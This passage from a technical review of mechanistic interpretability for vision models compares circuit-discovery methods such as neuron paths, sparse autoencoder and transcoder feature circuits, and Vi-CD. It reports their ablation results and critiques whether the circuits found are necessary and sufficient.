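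The first score uses an actual ablation, so it avoids the errors of a gradient estimate. The second makes the circuits easier to read, but it favours connections that leave the concept unchanged. For example, the images that most excite a wheel channel may be close-ups of wheels, which hardly excite a car detector. The method would then drop the connection from wheel to car, even if the car detector depends on it. Like CLA, the method leaves out inhibition, because it sets negative sensitivity scores to zero.

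Kwon and colleagues tested the circuits by zeroing every neuron in them and measuring the average class logit on 100 random ImageNet photographs. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of neurons from outside the circuits and the same number from anywhere in the network.

| Average logit | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
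| Without the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Without an equal number of outside neurons | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |
| Without an equal number of random neurons | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |

The circuits contain neurons that matter for these photographs. Part of the gap may come from the choice of roots, which are unusually active on the photograph. Many neurons outside the circuits may be nearly inactive, so zeroing them would change little. A comparison with equally active neurons outside the circuit, similar to the CatFish test, would be stricter. The test also doesn't check whether removing the circuits harms the recognition of unrelated images.

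Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are both faithful and complete, but they never run a circuit alone. Their test of neurons outside the circuit removes only as many as the circuit contains and leaves the rest of the network in place. A logit of 16.12 therefore shows that the removed neurons matter little, but not that the circuit could work alone.

For transformers they report accuracy instead of logits, because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits.

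| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 76.61 | 81.92 | 62.19 |
| Without the circuits | 58.47 | 36.92 | 23.78 |
| Without an equal number of random neurons | 77.19 | 81.34 | 59.75 |

The damage varies widely. ViT-B/32 loses 18 percentage points, while Swin-T, which computes attention within small windows of the image, loses 45.

Kwon and colleagues also compared their connections with CLA's in the last block of ResNet-50. They deleted edges in order of score, and in a second test added them in the same order. CLA's curves were slightly steeper, so it ranked the edges at least as well. Kwon and colleagues argue that their method captures more of the image's content because it covers many concepts, and they report a larger drop in performance in the deletion test. Adding edges comes closer to testing whether a circuit is sufficient, but they did this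 for only one block and left the rest of the network intact.

They then asked 33 people to judge pictures of the circuits. On a five-point scale, the average scores were 3.65 for relevance to the photograph, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for representing what several photographs share. More than 90% found the connections appropriate. People can judge from the pictures whether two neurons look related, but not whether the network uses the connection between them. The Semantic Flow Score already selects neurons that respond to the same images, so some of this agreement is expected.

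The circuits helped explain why ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Zeroing a circuit for soccer ball features raised the schipperke logit the most, and doubling the activations of a circuit for black objects also raised it. A single circuit for the whole photograph would have mixed the two influences.

### One neuron per layer

Ranking neurons one at a time can leave whole layers out of a circuit. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary ViT-B/16 with MAE-B/16, a model of the same architecture that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The highest-scoring MLP neurons were distributed across the layers in nearly opposite ways in the two models. The paper's method therefore searches for a path with one MLP neuron in each layer and scores the neurons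 together.

Let w̄_n be the normal activation of the neuron chosen in layer n, and F the probability of the image's correct label. The joint attribution score scales all the chosen neurons up from zero together and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{JAS}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\int_0^1\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F(\alpha\bar w_1,\dots,\alpha\bar w_N)}{\partial w_l}\,d\alpha$$

The search tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score. It then looks for the best neuron to add from the second layer, and so on. Unlike CLA, it never revises an earlier choice. The result is also a list of neurons rather than a set of edges, because the method doesn't check whether the neuron in one layer feeds the neuron in the next.

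The score doesn't quite measure what the neurons contribute together, because the formula multiplies each activation by the other neurons' gradients as well as its own. If it used only the neuron's own gradient, the integral would equal the fall in probability from setting all the chosen neurons to zero. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0, and another has an activation of 0.1 and a constant gradient of 0.1. Setting both to zero would lower the probability by 0.01, but the score is (5 + 0.1) × (0 + 0.1), or 0.51. A very active neuron that doesn't affect the probability can therefore raise the score. For ViT-L/32, a larger model, the reported score was 1.0086, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

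The ablation results are more informative. For each ImageNet validation image, Wang, Liu and colleagues found a path, set its neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy. They compared this with removing the most active neuron in each layer, and with removing an "influence pattern", a path that an earlier method selects by multiplying the gradients from each neuron to the next.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/32 | MAE-B/16 |
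|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron path removed | −2.40 | −3.81 | −5.28 | −26.50 |
| Influence pattern removed | −0.50 | −1.24 | −1.41 | −15.67 |
| Most active neurons removed | +0.07 | −0.15 | +0.16 | −2.80 |

In the Base-size models, a path contains 12 of 36,864 MLP neurons, so even the smaller losses are notable. Doubling these neurons' activations raised accuracy by 2.04 to 7.28 points. The search for these neurons requires the correct label, so this isn't a practical way to improve a classifier.

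The paths also varied systematically between classes. Images of the same class often shared neurons, and classes with similar meanings tended to use similar ones.

### Strong links and whole paths

CLA and *Granular Concept Circuits* both build circuits from links between neighbouring layers, but two strong links don't necessarily make a strong path. For example, a car channel might get its signal from a wheel channel in half the photographs and influence a vehicle channel only in the other half. CLA averages each link over all the photographs, so both links would look strong even though no wheel signal reaches the vehicle channel.

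Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, score whole paths from input to output. They fade the image in from a baseline, as EAP-IG does, and multiply the gradients along the path at each step:

$$C_{i_0,\dots,i_L}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial a_{i_L}}{\partial a_{i_{L-1}}}\cdots\frac{\partial a_{i_1}}{\partial a_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial a_{i_0}}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

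Here i_0 to i_L are the units along the path, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the full image. The contributions of all paths sum exactly to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A small 12-layer network with 128 neurons in each layer has about 10²⁸ paths, so Liu and colleagues developed a search that finds the strongest ones without listing them all.

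They applied this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3", because the large positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 paths to that score nearly cancelled. A method that considers only net effect would discard this neuron, and one that ignores inhibition would miss half of what it does. Liu and colleagues also found opposing contributions between pairs of attention heads in ViT-B/16.

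The sums describe paths inside the intact network, where every other unit still affects the gradients. A few paths could add up to 90% of the output and still produce much less if they ran alone.

### Concepts spread over several channels

A concept doesn't have to match a channel. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) groups image segments that produce similar activations in the network and treats each group as a concept. It weights the link between two concepts in different layers by how often moving the earlier layer's activations towards the first concept would also move the later layer's activations towards the second. In the paper's experiments, suppressing these concepts lowered accuracy faster than suppressing random directions. In a study with 33 people, 70% thought *Granular Concept Circuits* captured more meaningful and varied concepts than VCC.

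In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) deal with the opposite problem, a channel that responds to several unrelated things. They take the 100 images that excite it most and group them by which channels in the previous layer contribute to the response. This splits the channel into "virtual" neurons, such as one for hairy dogs and one for mazes. Images within each group were more alike, as measured with CLIP, than when they grouped images by activation, but they didn't test the groups by ablation. Hamblin and colleagues' separate circuits for terriers and metal cylinders are stronger evidence for this kind of split, because each circuit lost its response to the other category before its own.

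### Removing a circuit and running it alone

Most of these experiments remove a circuit and measure the damage. *Query Circuits* (2025) calls this a necessity test and distinguishes it from a sufficiency test, which runs the circuit alone. Like corrupting and restoring a single head, the two tests can give different results. A circuit can pass the necessity test and fail the sufficiency test if the network also needs parts outside it.

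In two studies of other kinds of model, disabling a few components could disrupt a behaviour, but reproducing it often required many more. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked edges with EAP-IG in four language models. Corrupting only the top 20 edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, but the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often large. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) examined how vision-language models judge directions such as left and right. In one of them, Gemma, ablating four or fewer heads eliminated the effect on some datasets. In all the models, however, the circuits alone recovered none of the behaviour at most sizes and improved only when they included nearly all the heads.

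Of the three main methods, Wang, Liu and colleagues come closest to a sufficiency test. They used 40 images of each class to choose the five most frequent path neurons in each layer, then zeroed all the other MLP neurons and tested the network on ten new images of the same class. With 60 of the 36,864 MLP neurons left, accuracy was 54.1%. Keeping the most active neurons instead gave 53.2%, so the large advantage path neurons had in the removal tests almost disappeared.

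Even the 54.1% is hard to interpret, because all the attention heads remained and the path wasn't tested alone. The researchers also used the zebra neurons only on photographs of zebras, without a false-alarm correction like Andrade and Konkle's. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that keeping more than five neurons per layer lowered accuracy. This may be because a smaller set pushes the network more strongly towards one class.

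Anani and colleagues tested circuits of channels in isolation by zeroing every other channel at the output of each block of ResNet-101. The full network was right 78% of the time. With an ordinary ranking of channels, accuracy peaked at 83% with 70% of the channels. When they kept only channels that the ranking selected consistently across random subsets of the images, accuracy peaked at 95% with 34% of the channels. These circuits are sufficient to produce the right label, but here too each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so the test can't show whether a zebra circuit would also label a horse a zebra.

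## Circuits built from learned features in vision transformers

One AlexNet channel responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. It makes a poor circuit node because an edge from it could carry either signal. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, neurons in vision transformers mix unrelated things even more than those in convolutional networks. That paper and several later ones therefore build circuits from features, which are units learned from the network's activations. Ideally, each feature responds to one thing, such as stripes or round fruit.

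### Sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each one a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. The residual replacement model uses this version:

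$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b,\qquad \varepsilon=x-\hat x$$

Here x is the residual stream at one position, and z lists the features' activations. TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared length of ε, the reconstruction error. If x is (3, 4) and x̂ is (3, 3), the error is (0, 1), and its squared length is 1/25, or 4%, of x's. The researchers accepted only autoencoders for which this fraction was less than 15%.

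They trained one for each layer of three Base-size models: a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, DINOv2 and CLIP. They labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Early features mostly detect colours and lines, and later ones detect objects and their parts. In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field looked at pictures of what excites each unit and rated whether they could see a pattern. In every layer, both groups found features easier to interpret than neurons. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like the gap between two objects.

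*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the images that most activate a feature can be misleading when the feature isn't tied to one place in the image. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues had a language model describe a feature from captions of image patches, then scored the description by how well a model could predict the feature's activations from it. They checked this score in a user study. The usual measures of autoencoder quality correlated neither with the score nor with one another, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that people can interpret the features.

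### The residual replacement model

The residual replacement model is a graph whose nodes are the features in each layer's residual stream, plus one error node per layer for whatever that layer's autoencoder missed. Edges connect only neighbouring layers. Attention heads and MLP blocks don't appear separately because the edges include their effects. The graph can therefore show that a stripe feature contributes to a zebra feature, but not which attention head moved the information. The circuits of Żukowska and colleagues do show which head moved it.

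The score of an edge from feature u to feature d is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where m is the target class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Suppose a stripe feature is 4 above its median, each unit of it raises a zebra feature by 0.5, and each unit of the zebra feature raises m by 2. The edge scores 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4.

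The search starts in the last layer with the k features that matter most to the class. It then works back one layer at a time to the first, picking the k features in each layer with the highest total scores on edges into those already chosen. Unlike Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA), this search accounts for the effect on the final answer.

The researchers want only the total score across patch positions, so they combine the positions before the backward pass instead of running a separate pass for every feature at every position. This makes scoring about 200 times faster, so scoring a photograph takes a few seconds, but the resulting circuit does not distinguish between positions. The researchers also correct the gradients with LibraGrad, which removes or rescales noisy backward paths.

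For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit with three features per layer starts with green colour in layers 0 to 5. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. Many of the strongest edges join features that point in nearly the same direction, which the researchers take as a sign that the residual stream preserves features from layer to layer. Much of the diagram therefore shows information being stored rather than the network computing something new.

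The target can also be a feature, such as a detector of upward-bulging curves in the ViT. The circuit for this detector runs from colour contrast to lines to curves, much like the circuits researchers had traced by hand in InceptionV1.

### How faithful the feature circuits are

The researchers tested circuits for 1,500 ImageNet photographs with the usual faithfulness ratio, using median activations for ablation. They measured faithfulness at 11 circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, capped each value at 1, and reported the area under the curve.

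| Faithfulness, area under the curve (%) | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature circuits, full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Feature circuits without gradient correction | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Feature circuits chosen by CLA | 56.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Neuron circuits, full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |

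Features clearly make better nodes than neurons here, and correcting the gradients helps a lot. But the 94.1% is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, not the faithfulness of the three-feature circuits in the diagrams. The random neurons' score suggests that the size axis is linear, because a circuit that recovers nothing until it has half the units, then improves steadily to a perfect score with all of them, would get exactly 25% on such an axis. If so, circuits that keep more than half the features carry half the weight in the score, and those that keep less than 1% carry only a hundredth.

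On that reading, a method that recovered nothing with 5% of the features and everything with 10% would still score 92.5%. CLIP's 82.3% would mean that its circuits do not recover everything even with more than 10% of the features, since smaller circuits can account for at most 10 of the 17.7 missing points. The table is therefore much better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for a claim about compactness.

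In a separate test of the links, the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer and measured how far its features in later layers fell. The ViT's circuits scored 54.5%, against 35.6% for random features and 57.2% for CLA, which selects features for this kind of influence. The links are therefore real, though CLA finds slightly stronger ones that matter less to the answer.

### Removing a spurious cue

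ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and classifiers learn to use it as a shortcut. The researchers took seven classes with known shortcuts, drew the three-feature circuit for one photograph from each class, identified the spurious feature by hand and ablated it. For "freight car", they found a graffiti feature in layer 9 that feeds the freight-car feature in layer 10, alongside features for containers and wheels.

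Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. The ViT's score for telling images that show only the cue from images that contain the real object rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. SpuFix, a method that analyses each class's whole training set, reached 0.917. Getting most of SpuFix's gain from one photograph per class is impressive, and the improvement shows that these features affect the original network's decisions. But the researchers knew which cues to look for, so the test doesn't measure how often someone would notice an unknown one.

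### Transcoders as nodes

A transcoder is a close relative of the autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding a vector, it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output from a few active features, so it can take the block's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from one layer also contribute to the predicted outputs of later blocks:

$$z^{l}=\phi\big(W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{l}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W^{\,l'\to l}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{l'}$$

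Here x^l is the input of layer l's MLP block, ŷ^l is the predicted output, and φ keeps most features at zero.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT. They calculated how strongly one feature drives another directly from the weights, which are the same for every image, so this step doesn't require running the network. They then multiplied each weight by how often the two features are active together, because strongly connected features may almost never be active at the same time. This produced one circuit for the whole model, from which they extracted a smaller one for each class.

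To test it, they replaced the ten most important upstream features of a class with their average values and measured accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, the ViT's from 0.70 to 0.44 and DINO's from 0.76 to 0.62. Removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy to 0.66, so changes of a few points mean little, but the fall to 0.22 is much larger.

Chen and colleagues also build circuits for particular inputs, summing edge scores over patch positions. On CLIP, these circuits were on average 24.4% more faithful than circuits built from autoencoders with the same number of features and sparsity. Their faithfulness ratio compares a circuit with the "full graph". If that graph consists only of transcoder features, a perfect score means the circuit matches the transcoder replacement, and the ratio doesn't measure the replacement's own errors.

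Their test on spurious cues used Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. They found one circuit for land backgrounds and one for water backgrounds, then ablated every feature that belonged to only one circuit. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 when they used an ordinary autoencoder. Accuracy on land birds on land fell from 0.98 to 0.95. They report no results for birds on water, so part of the gain could come from the model answering "waterbird" more often in general.

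### Swapping out the MLP blocks

The direct way to test a replacement is to run the network with it. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) did this with CLIP. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their transcoders for ViT-B/32 captured about 90% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Replacing the last five MLP blocks at every position gave an accuracy of 80.44%, compared with 80.42% for the original model, but replacing all 12 reduced it to 68.90%. Small errors in the early layers grow as later layers build on them. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell less, from 84.34% to 80.94%.

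Replacing all 12 blocks at only the class token did not reduce accuracy, which was 80.86%. However, the original blocks still processed the other 49 positions, so they still did most of the visual processing.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, matched the original model much more closely by using separate transcoders for each layer of OpenCLIP. They studied how the model recognises icons for abstract ideas, such as fire standing for "angry". Replacing all 12 MLP blocks lowered accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%. The replacement model still gave a different top answer from the original on about one image in ten, which the accuracy figures don't show.

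Their transcoders also allowed 1,024 active features at each position, where Chatzoudis and colleagues allowed 128. The vector that these features describe has only 768 numbers, so the description is longer than the original, even though each feature may be easier to interpret than a neuron. This may be a general problem with images. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) presented *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit with more than 80 trained autoencoders for vision models, and found that effective autoencoders for these models can be much less sparse than those for language models.

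Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a replacement layer will preserve the model's predictions. In language models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders had reconstruction errors within the range of those of sparse versions of the MLP's own neurons, yet changed the model's predictions substantially more.

Even a replacement model with the same outputs as the original network could compute them differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Cross-layer transcoders seem especially prone to this problem. If the network uses stripes to detect fur and fur to detect a zebra, a stripe feature in layer 2 could learn to write the zebra signal directly into layer 9, and the circuit would omit the fur step. The residual replacement model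 can't skip layers this way, because its edges come from gradients through the original blocks.

### What the error nodes carry

In language-model circuits built from transcoders, the replacement model reproduces the original exactly on a given prompt because error nodes absorb whatever the features miss (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The match would be exact even if the features were useless. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) treats these errors as sources in the graph, like the input, so they feed later features but nothing in the graph explains them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes autoencoder circuits in language models that depend heavily on error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and the circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

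In the residual replacement model, error nodes are candidates for the circuit alongside features. One error node helps produce a feature for the left side of objects. In the Granny Smith circuit, the error seems to matter between layers 8 and 9, where the Granny Smith feature first appears, so the most interesting step in the diagram may depend partly on an error that nobody has interpreted. The faithfulness scores don't separate the contribution of the features from that of the errors, but ablating every error node would show the difference.

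### Necessary but not enough

Ding and colleagues report the smallest circuits relative to the number of available features. An average circuit has 162 of 589,824 features, or 0.03%. People could often interpret the circuits. Three annotators judged 300 pairs, each matching a concept in the circuit with the icon's meaning. Among pairs with a majority verdict, 74.6% had a specific connection, compared with 22.9% for mismatched pairs.

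The circuits are necessary. Adding strong noise to their most important features raised the negative log-probability of the right answer by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how much of the circuit the noise covered. Adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside the circuit raised it by at most 0.006.

By contrast, when the circuit ran alone, with noise on everything else, it did about as well as a random circuit of the same size. The researchers then restored outside features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% of them recovered 50% of the target logit, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. A random circuit never recovered, even with all the outside features restored, because the real circuit's features were still missing.

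Ding and colleagues call the circuit a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement. But if the 4% refers to all features outside the circuit, the complement contains about 23,600 features, or roughly 145 for each one in the circuit. Only about 5% of features are active on any one image, so the complement would include most of the active ones. Noise is a harsh form of ablation, and the circuit might do better if average values were used instead. As it stands, the experiment is evidence that the 162 features are important, but not that they can recognise the icon without the rest of the network.

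## Class circuits in ViT-B and OpenCLIP

Ding and colleagues' feature circuits did no better than random ones when run alone. Żukowska and colleagues mainly test a circuit by running it alone. In April 2026 they published Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), which adapts ACDC to vision transformers and searches for the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks that a network needs to recognise one class. They tested it on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

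### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

For a zebra circuit, Żukowska and colleagues take 128 zebra photographs from ForAug, a dataset that pairs ImageNet images with inpainted versions of the same scene. They use only photographs that the full model classifies correctly, so its accuracy on them is 100% by construction. Vi-CD stores every node's output on the inpainted scenes and then tests edges one at a time, as ACDC does. During each test, node v receives

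$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,\hat r_u+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

where r̂_u is what sender u produces in the current run, r_u(x̃) is its stored output on the empty scene, and i_uv is 1 until Vi-CD deletes the edge. Suppose Vi-CD has deleted the edge from a stripe head to a late MLP block but kept the edge from that block to the output. The MLP block then works without the zebra's stripes, and the edge that remains passes on the weakened result.

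The published equation has r_u(x) in place of r̂_u. This notation could also mean the sender's output in an undisturbed run on the photograph, a reading that Hanna and colleagues rule out in a footnote to their similar formula for language models. With undisturbed outputs, deleting an edge between two heads could never affect the answer, and the 157 edges into the output, 7.7% of the reduced graph, would be enough to reproduce the full model exactly. The search would then have deleted all edges between heads and MLP blocks as useless. Vi-CD's circuits contain such edges, so Żukowska and colleagues presumably used the current outputs.

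Vi-CD judges each deletion by the target class's logit. They give no formula for this test, but their description fits

$$\ell_A(H)-\ell_A(H\setminus\{u\to v\})<\delta$$

where ℓ_A is the average logit for class A, H is the candidate circuit so far and δ is a threshold. If deleting an edge lowers the "zebra" logit by less than δ, the edge goes. (The paper's appendix has the rule the other way round, which may be a slip or a difference in sign.)

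Żukowska and colleagues set the threshold δ separately for each class, aiming for the smallest circuit that retains more than 80% of the model's performance. For ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.0164 for miniature poodles to 0.0715 for garbage trucks, with 0.0551 for zebras. OpenCLIP's thresholds are roughly a hundred times smaller, probably because its similarity scores vary much less than ViT-B's logits. As in ACDC, the threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage, so keeping the circuit usable depends on the performance check.

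The Vi-CD experiments also cap each run at 900 visited nodes. The reduced graph has only 170 nodes: the embedded image, 144 heads, 12 attention inputs, 12 MLP blocks and the output. If Vi-CD visits each node once, the cap never takes effect. If a "visit" means testing one edge, the search would leave more than half of the 2,041 edges untested. Those edges can't all have stayed in the circuit, because many of the reported circuits contain less than 10% of the graph.

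### Under a tenth of the edges

The benchmark compares Vi-CD with EAP, with EAP-IG at 3, 5 and 10 blending steps, and with random deletion, all on the same reduced graph, and measures each circuit's accuracy on photographs of its own class. On ViT-B, Vi-CD reached near-perfect accuracy with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and the number of steps made little difference. EAP's accuracy stayed close to that of random deletion at every circuit size. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again did well with very small circuits, while the other methods' accuracy stayed low until they kept far more of the graph.

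A tenfold gap means that EAP-IG barely found a circuit. If Vi-CD needs 8% of the edges, EAP-IG needs 80%, which is most of the network.

Bhaskar and colleagues had found the same ranking in GPT-2 Small, where ACDC's circuit matched the model's outputs more closely than an EAP circuit of equal size. Syed and colleagues had ranked EAP above ACDC overall, but they measured overlap with hand-traced circuits instead of running the circuits each method found.

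It isn't clear how many classes the benchmark covers. Żukowska and colleagues write in the main text that they extracted circuits for each ImageNet class, which would be 1,000, but in the appendix they name Imagenette, a subset of ten classes that are easy to classify. Their table of thresholds lists 20 classes: the ten from Imagenette, plus zebra, tabby cat and eight dog breeds. They also use circuits for three kinds of gun, which aren't in the table. Since every class needs its own threshold, the benchmark probably covers ten or 20 classes, and the result may not hold for harder ones.

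Setting a threshold for each class could also favour Vi-CD. The 20 ViT-B thresholds all fall on an evenly spaced grid of 50 values between 0.0001 and 0.1, which suggests that Żukowska and colleagues picked each one from as many as 50 candidates. A greedy search can return quite different circuits at neighbouring thresholds, and the best of 50 will look better than a typical one. EAP and EAP-IG rank the edges only once, so there are fewer chances of a lucky result. Comparing the methods at several sizes reduces this advantage, and tuning seems unlikely to account for a tenfold gap. But Żukowska and colleagues mention no separate test photographs when they describe the benchmark, so Vi-CD's circuits may also be fitted to the 128 images used in the search.

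The paper doesn't link to any code, so other researchers would have to rebuild the method to check its findings. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, where Żukowska and colleagues work, lists the paper only as a preprint. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication.

### Why EAP might fail on images

Żukowska and colleagues don't test why EAP does so badly on ViT-B, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

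EAP may be misled by saturation, where the gradient on the clean photograph is close to zero even though a large change would affect the output. EAP-IG's consistent lead over EAP fits this explanation. Żukowska and colleagues applied the gradient methods to the target logit, so any saturation would have to occur inside the network.

Evidence from language models supports a broader version of this idea. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of attribution patching's error to the way the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the component that changes. If δ is now the change in an activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the error is approximately

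$$\Delta-\hat\Delta\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here Δ is the true effect of patching and Δ̂ is the estimate from the gradient. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate, which requires one extra backward pass for each component. They also divide the term's size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

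In the earlier example of an edge carrying a number z, patching changed z from 6 to −2 and lowered the probability of "zebra" by 0.878, but EAP predicted a fall of only 0.020. The correction term is −0.079, so the reliability score is about 4, a clear sign that the EAP estimate is unreliable. The corrected estimate, −0.098, is still far too small. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path into equal steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate is −0.920, within 5% of the true value.

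They tested the correction on heads and neurons in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On GPT-2's name-completion task, five steps reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18.1% to 3.0% of the range of true effects. But in Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the activations changed too much for one correction.

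Images could be a hard case for the same reason. The leading error grows with the square of the change, and inpainting an animal alters many patches at once, while the name-completion task replaces a single name. Zhang and Wang didn't test image models or individual edges, but one could calculate their reliability score for ViT-B.

Interactions between edges could matter even if every estimate were exact. EAP scores each edge with the rest of the network intact, but a circuit with 10% of the edges is missing the other 90%. Vi-CD tests each edge after earlier deletions, so it can detect when those deletions have made an edge indispensable.

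To separate the two explanations, a researcher could measure the true effect of every edge in the intact ViT-B, which takes 2,041 patched runs per photograph, and build circuits from the edges with the largest effects. If these circuits worked, the problem would be EAP's poor estimates, and if they also failed, it would be scoring edges separately. When Hanna and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 Small, the result depended on the task. On name completion, circuits built from true effects reached a faithfulness above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 with the same measure. On a task of naming a thing's category, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, but circuits built from true effects were not fully faithful.

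EAP could also fail because it misses a few edges that everything else depends on. In ViT-B's reduced graph, only 25 edges leave the embedded image. If a ranking drops all of them, the rest of the circuit receives only the empty scene, however well the ranking scores the other edges. Hanna and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small on a subject-verb agreement task. EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges. When Hanna and colleagues removed the disconnected parts, nothing remained of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. Żukowska and colleagues don't report how many of their EAP circuits were cut off from the image.

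The methods may also treat inhibition differently. EAP normally ranks edges by absolute score, so it keeps strong edges that lower the "zebra" logit. If Vi-CD applies its threshold to the signed change, it deletes those edges, because removing them raises the logit. Photographs of zebras are easier to classify correctly without inhibition, which could account for part of Vi-CD's lead. Ranking EAP's edges by signed score would show how much of the lead comes from this difference.

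### Logit or KL divergence

The choice of output measure raises the same problem. Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence partly because a logit difference can keep rising past the model's own value. They saw this when an early version of ACDC maximised the logit difference on the name-completion task. During one run, the candidate circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the hand-traced circuit. The search also missed the heads that work against the right answer.

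The scores show how well each search separated the edges of the hand-traced circuit from the others, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. On name completion, replacing the KL divergence with the logit difference lowered ACDC's score from 0.869 to 0.589. On the date task, the score was 0.853 with the KL divergence and 0.461 with the task's own measure, a difference in probabilities.

Żukowska and colleagues compared the two criteria on both vision models, using 15 thresholds for each combination of model and criterion. They plot the accuracy and size of the resulting circuits for each class but draw no conclusion from the plot. They describe these as class circuits in the text but as circuits for misleading text in the caption. The plot has reference lines at 70% accuracy and 70% sparsity, which is a much looser standard than near-perfect accuracy with under 10% of the edges, whether "sparsity"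 means the share kept or the share removed.

The choice of thresholds may also have disadvantaged the KL divergence. For ViT-B, the KL thresholds ranged from 0.00000005 to 0.2, compared with 0.005 to 0.1 for the logit. Żukowska and colleagues don't give the spacing. If the thresholds were evenly spaced, like the class thresholds, all but one of the KL thresholds were 0.014 or higher, and the search could have skipped the most useful values. The main argument for the target logit is therefore that it is closer to the classification decision.

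### What accuracy on one class leaves out

Żukowska and colleagues define a class circuit by its performance on images that the model correctly assigns to that class, so a circuit that labels every image "zebra" would get a perfect score for the zebra class.

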